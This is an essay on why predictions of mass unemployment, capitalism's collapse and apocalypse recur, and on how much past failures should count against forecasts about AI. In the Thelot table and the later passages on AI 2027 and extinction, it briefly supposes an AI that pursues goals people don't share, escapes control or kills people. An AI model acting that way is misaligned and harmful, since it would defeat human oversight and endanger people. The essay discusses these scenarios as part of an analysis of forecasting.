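| Departures from exposed jobs | Falling | More layoffs than in other jobs |
| Most exposed occupations' share of employment | Falling by about 5 percent a decade | Falling faster than farming did, by more than 25 percent a decade |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1 percent in a year | Much faster growth, led by industries that use AI |

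Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among workers with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI. Anton Korinek, who helped to write Anthropic's scenarios, told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and the resulting productivity gains were growing.

Jobs and output need to be read together because a recession would also cause layoffs, as firms that sell less need fewer people. If AI were replacing workers, firms in industries exposed to AI would produce as much or more with fewer people, and output per hour there would rise quickly.

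## Why predictions of an end recur, and whether past failures count

People have been predicting mass unemployment for two centuries, and it had not begun by late 2026. Many of these predictions failed, which leads some people to conclude that the new ones will fail too. But several well-known forecasters claimed less than people remember, and some were partly right.

### Six forecasts about work

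In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, withdrawing his earlier view that machines benefited everyone. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year, half the workers build a machine, so the workforce produces only half the usual amount of food and other goods. The next year, the employer still makes £2,000 but has only £5,500 left for wages, and more than half of his workers lose their jobs. Ricardo expected employers' savings to pay for new jobs later, and he thought real machines spread too gradually to cause such a sudden loss.

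In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. But Ricardo was right that machines could harm many workers for a long time. Factories quickly wiped out the trades of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. By one estimate, British real wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, a period longer than most working lives.

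In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and suggested that people might then work 15 hours a week. He called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) checked these predictions for Britain. Income per person in 2011 was already just over five times its 1931 level. Men's working time, averaged over the year, had fallen only from about 48 hours a week to about 35. But men also lived longer and spent more years in retirement. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931, which Crafts calculates is more than Keynes would have expected. Keynes was right about growth and partly right about free time, though most of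 the extra hours came in retirement.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American intellectuals, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. It also made forecasts that people could check sooner. It expected growth in output per hour, already more than 3.5 percent a year, to speed up, and thought private firms might soon stop creating new jobs in significant numbers.

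Unemployment fell from about 5.5 percent to 3.5 percent within five years, and productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. In August 1964, Johnson had set up a commission to study the problem. Mitchell, in *Automation and full employment*, credits government stimulus with reducing unemployment before the commission reported. It concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) considers this true of the 1960s but notes that economists disagree about whether it will stay true. The memorandum was right that people with little education would be especially at risk. In March 2015, American unemployment was 6.0 percent among people whose education ended with high school and 3.5 percent among those with a bachelor's degree.

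In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) compared workers with farm horses, which tractors had replaced. Labour's share of American income did fall after 2000, but the number of people with jobs kept growing. Roger Partridge, chair of a New Zealand think tank, reports on Breaking Views that American employment rose from 124 million in 1995 to 158 million in early 2020.

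In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who expected that within 30 years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted. Those 30 years have passed, and global unemployment is about 5 percent. Rifkin was right that American factories would need fewer people. They employed about 17 million in 1995 and employ fewer than 13 million now.

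In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated what machines could technically do and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Total employment grew over the next ten years, though the second decade runs until 2033. Retail sales jobs, which they had rated as high-risk, shrank as a share of employment, but probably more because of online shopping than because of machines in shops.

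### Why people underestimate new work

People can easily picture a weaver losing his job to a power loom, but nobody in 1815 could foresee that his daughter might operate a telegraph. Mokyr and colleagues found that economists of the time largely overlooked new products, which created new industries. Factories also needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. According to the MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020), more than 60 percent of the jobs Americans did in 2018 were of kinds that did not exist in 1940.

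Partridge gives the example of cash machines, which people in the early 1980s expected to eliminate bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the United States had more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. But the number of tellers has fallen a great deal since 2010 as customers have moved to banking on their phones. This makes the example less reassuring, because new work can delay the loss of an occupation for thirty years without preventing it.

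This explanation fits the record well. It shows why even honest, careful forecasters would tend to be too pessimistic about jobs. But it helps predict the future only if people can do the new jobs more cheaply than machines can.

Bad economic times may also make people more likely to blame machines. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak. Keynes first gave his essay as lectures in 1928, after a poor decade for Britain, and the fears of the early 1960s followed a recession. During the Great Depression, some economists blamed machines for unemployment, but one, Alvin Hansen, feared instead that innovation was running out. These examples are selected, and nobody has counted the worries that appeared in good times. Fear of AI fits the pattern poorly, since it was widespread in 2026 although the American economy was growing.

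### Hope, fear and the survival of capitalism

Forecasts of the end of capitalism have a similar history. Marx is the best-known example, but Francesco Boldizzoni's book *Foretelling the End of Capitalism* covers dozens of thinkers. Luban (2021) points out in *The long history of forecasting capitalism's demise* that nearly all of them are European or American.

In the interview *Always Dying, Yet Never Dead*, Kaiser-Schatzlein (2020) asked Boldizzoni why forecasters of capitalism's end went wrong. He thinks they had a moral motive, either desire for that end or fear of it. Keynes and Joseph Schumpeter both watched governments take more control of the economy between the wars, and both thought the old capitalism was dying. Keynes welcomed the change because he disliked Victorian values, while Schumpeter admired them and dreaded it. In the 1960s the philosopher Herbert Marcuse welcomed the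 counterculture as a rebellion against capitalism, and the sociologist Daniel Bell feared it for much the same reason.

Hope alone cannot explain these forecasts, because people with opposite hopes made them. Boldizzoni also blames too much faith in theories of history. He thinks Marx relied too heavily on the idea that changes in technology eventually change society. If he is right, anyone who predicts a new economic system from better machines alone is repeating Marx's mistake.

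Writing for Rorotoko, Boldizzoni argues that capitalism survives because Western societies are hierarchical and individualistic, not because of its efficiency or the virtues of markets. These traits took centuries to form, so no crisis can quickly remove them. He compares delivery riders, who need the work, with serfs who depended on a lord.

This is a plausible reason to expect private ownership and large differences in power to last, but a weaker reason to expect wage labour to last. The riders need pay from their employer and the employer needs riders, but AI could end the employer's need for them. Boldizzoni's theory is also hard to test, because almost any society in which capitalism survived can be described as hierarchical or individualistic.

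### Last days and a world renewed

Some critics see the fear of AI as a new version of a religious story. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes six steps that many prophecies of the end share and finds all six in predictions about AI.

| Step | In religious prophecy | In predictions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Sin and suffering | Weak bodies and limited minds |
| A prophecy | A messiah or a judgment is coming | Superintelligence is coming |
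| A time of trials | War, famine and disaster | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Mortal danger | Good and evil fight a last battle | AI pursues goals that people don't share |
| A rescue | God intervenes | Researchers learn to control AI |
| A perfect world | The kingdom of heaven | Abundance and freedom from the body |

The similarity is real, and especially clear in the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him calling the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". A familiar story may well spread more easily. But Thelot's steps are so general that they would also fit a campaign against a deadly disease, with an outbreak as the time of trials and a vaccine as the rescue. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. That doesn't follow, because we can't tell from the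 shape of a story whether the danger is real.

The timing also counts against a purely religious explanation. Christians expected the last days for many centuries before the Industrial Revolution, yet hardly anyone then feared that machines would end civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. People had just seen industrial weapons kill millions, and reasoned that later weapons would be worse. The British politician Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war.

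### How an apocalypse comes to seem imminent

Landau-Taylor thinks such fears have usually developed in the same way since then. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is often sound. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Then some of them describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, which rests on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story and leave out the qualifications. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

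His examples include physicist Leo Szilard's 1950 warning about cobalt bombs, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s, and the 1980s fear that soot from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter". He expects predictions about AI to follow the same course. If popular fear of AI began with ChatGPT in 2022, it should fade between about 2042 and 2052.

The most useful part of this account is the step from "possible" to "soon", because it gives readers something specific to check. An argument that superintelligence could kill everyone is not evidence that anyone will build it by 2030. The 20 or 30 years are a loose estimate, since by Landau-Taylor's own account the fear of worldwide radiation lasted only "a decade or two". Fading interest is poor evidence that a danger has passed. He thinks people are losing interest in climate catastrophe, for example, but the planet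 has kept warming. He accepts that each prediction deserves to be considered on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918.

### Who gains from alarm and reassurance

A frightening forecast can make its author famous. Rifkin's book was a bestseller, and Partridge argues that writers like him build careers on warnings. Researchers who warn of a danger may also receive money to study it. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some heads of AI companies of wanting regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

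People who offer reassurance can also benefit from it. Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money if governments restrict it. Partridge uses the record of failed predictions to argue for open markets and secure property rights, and an earlier essay in the same series dismissed the outcry over cuts to public services. AI companies can profit from both messages by telling investors that AI will do most work and telling voters that there will still be plenty of jobs.

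The evidence that alarm pays better consists mostly of famous examples, which leave out the alarming books that sold poorly and were forgotten. To test the idea, someone would have to compare sales and funding for a large sample of alarming and reassuring forecasts. Even a clear difference would explain only why we hear so many warnings. It would not show that any particular warning was false.

Temperament may also matter. Geoffrey Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed".

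### What a prediction adds to the odds

If people predict an end whether or not one is near, the prediction itself is weak evidence. Suppose the chance that paid work will end within 30 years is 1 percent before anyone says anything. Suppose also that someone is certain to predict it if it is going to happen, and that there is an 80 percent chance of someone predicting it if it isn't. After hearing the prediction, the chance is

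(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0125,

or about 1.25 percent. The prediction has hardly changed anything. But it has not made the end less likely either. A long history of false alarms is a reason to ignore the alarm, and no reason to feel safer than before it sounded.

The argument behind the prediction can matter far more. Suppose robots start doing general physical work as cheaply as people, and this is 20 times as likely if paid work is about to end as if it isn't. The chance that paid work is about to end would then rise from 1.25 percent to about 20 percent.

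The result depends on how likely someone thought the outcome was before hearing the prediction. Someone who starts at 30 percent instead of 1 percent would be at about 35 percent after hearing it. The past matters mainly because it helps people choose a starting probability, which requires deciding which past cases resemble AI.

### Which past cases count

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the chance of an event from past cases. If the event has happened in s of n similar cases, the chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The numbers of cases below are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on which cases are counted.

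| Comparison class | Past cases | Cases that ended paid work | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important labour-saving machines | 50 | 0 | 2 percent |
| Machines that took over mental work | 5 | 0 | 14 percent |
| Machines that can do any human task | 0 | 0 | 50 percent |

The last figure is the even odds that the rule starts from. There are no past cases to change it, so it is not a forecast.

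There are good reasons to doubt that AI will affect work as looms and steam engines did. Mokyr and colleagues explain that early machines replaced human strength and dexterity but could not reason, read, hear or make quick decisions, so people still had plenty to do. They call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different if AI and robots acquire these abilities, though they add that people have said so many times before. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* similarly argues that machines used to replace backs and hands and are now beginning to replace brains.

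However, people have wrongly put machines in a new class before. Vickers and Ziebarth find a strong tendency to treat every technological revolution as unique. The 1964 memorandum quoted the US labour secretary as saying that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma, although computers at the time could not read or write a school essay.

Whether past failed predictions count against a new one depends on what the new machine can do. In 2026 AI can write software and prove theorems, which no earlier machine could, so the record of looms and tractors is a poor guide to its effect on programmers. But AI cannot yet rewire an old house or look after a class of small children. Until it can, the record of earlier machines, which left people with other work to do, still applies to the economy as a whole. That record becomes less useful as AI and robots come closer to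 doing everything.

The same problem arises with capitalism. Every prediction of its end has failed so far, which suggests that the next one will fail too. But feudalism and other economic systems ended after lasting for centuries, which suggests that capitalism will eventually end as well. Their history is very little help in predicting when, since feudalism took centuries to disappear.

Horses are the case that most troubles optimists. Britain had more than a million working horses at the peak, and almost none a generation later. Partridge replies that horses could not retrain, while the people who had worked with them became mechanics and drivers. This is a good reply as long as there is other work to retrain for. Ricardo had worried about the opposite case, in which a farmer replaces fifty men with horses because the horses produce more from the same food. He feared this would leave too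 many workers and make labourers poorer. But he thought that if the land produced more, the men might find work in factories or as servants, jobs a horse could not do.

People also differ from horses in that they own property and vote, so they could live well without being useful to an employer. The comparison is therefore much better as a warning about wages than as a forecast of how people would live.

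### Warnings that worked, and ends nobody can record

Some predictions fail because people act on them. In the 1970s most rich countries made industry clean up its pollution, and manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It would be unfair to count the warnings about pollution and ozone loss as mistakes. Boldizzoni similarly thinks that without forecasts of capitalism's collapse, nobody would have felt the need to reform it.

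This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. It is convincing only if someone can name what people did and show that it made the difference. Replacing the chemicals passes that test, but Baldwin's warning about bombers fails it, because governments tried to disarm and did not succeed. The war came and bombers destroyed whole cities, yet European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

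Predictions of human extinction pose a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. If 1,000 planets like ours each had a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, about 640 would still have historians after two centuries, and all of them could truthfully write that every prediction of extinction had failed. If the risk were 0.1 percent, about 998 would have historians, and they could write the same thing.

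A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker. This argument doesn't help people who predict the end of work or capitalism, because people would survive to observe either. It also doesn't apply to smaller disasters. If AI were close to being able to kill everyone, we might first expect accidents and attacks that killed some people, which historians could count.

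### When a failure should count against a method

A failed prediction is strong evidence against a forecaster's method if the forecaster was confident and gave a date. Suppose the method is equally likely to be good or worthless, and that predictions from a worthless method fail 95 percent of the time. If the forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the chance that the method is good falls from 50 percent to about 10 percent. If the forecaster had given the event only a 20 percent chance, it would fall only to about 46 percent.

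The 1964 memorandum does badly by this standard. It predicted faster productivity growth and hardly any new private jobs, and both predictions proved wrong within about a decade. Its reasoning about how cybernation was already changing the economy must have been faulty, and a later author who reasons the same way from a few years of data deserves less trust. Ricardo's method does much better, because he said what would happen under certain conditions and explained why those conditions might not hold.

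Predictions about AI often combine a conditional claim with a date, and the two should be judged separately. The claim "If machines can do every task, wages will collapse" has not failed, because machines can't do every task. If the prediction "Machines will do every task by 2030" fails, that will count against the way its author estimates dates. *AI 2027* moved its dates back, for example, which is a reason to trust its timing less but hardly any reason to doubt its argument about control.

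Careful authors often avoid giving dates. Landau-Taylor points out that this also means nobody can prove them wrong in public. A forecaster may have good reasons for not giving a date, but deserves no credit for avoiding a failed prediction that way.

A method should also lose credit if people keep using it after it has failed and change only the date. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and concluded that technology and even human thought were accelerating in the same way. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil also relies on accelerating curves and expects people and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. He improved the method by accepting that each technology levels off and assuming that a new one will then take over. But Adams's failure is still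 a reason to ask what would keep the next curve rising.

Forecasts that little will change deserve the same treatment. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that scientists had discovered all of the more important fundamental laws of physics. Einstein published his special theory of relativity two years later. In 1938 Hansen feared that growth was over, shortly before some of the fastest growth in American history.
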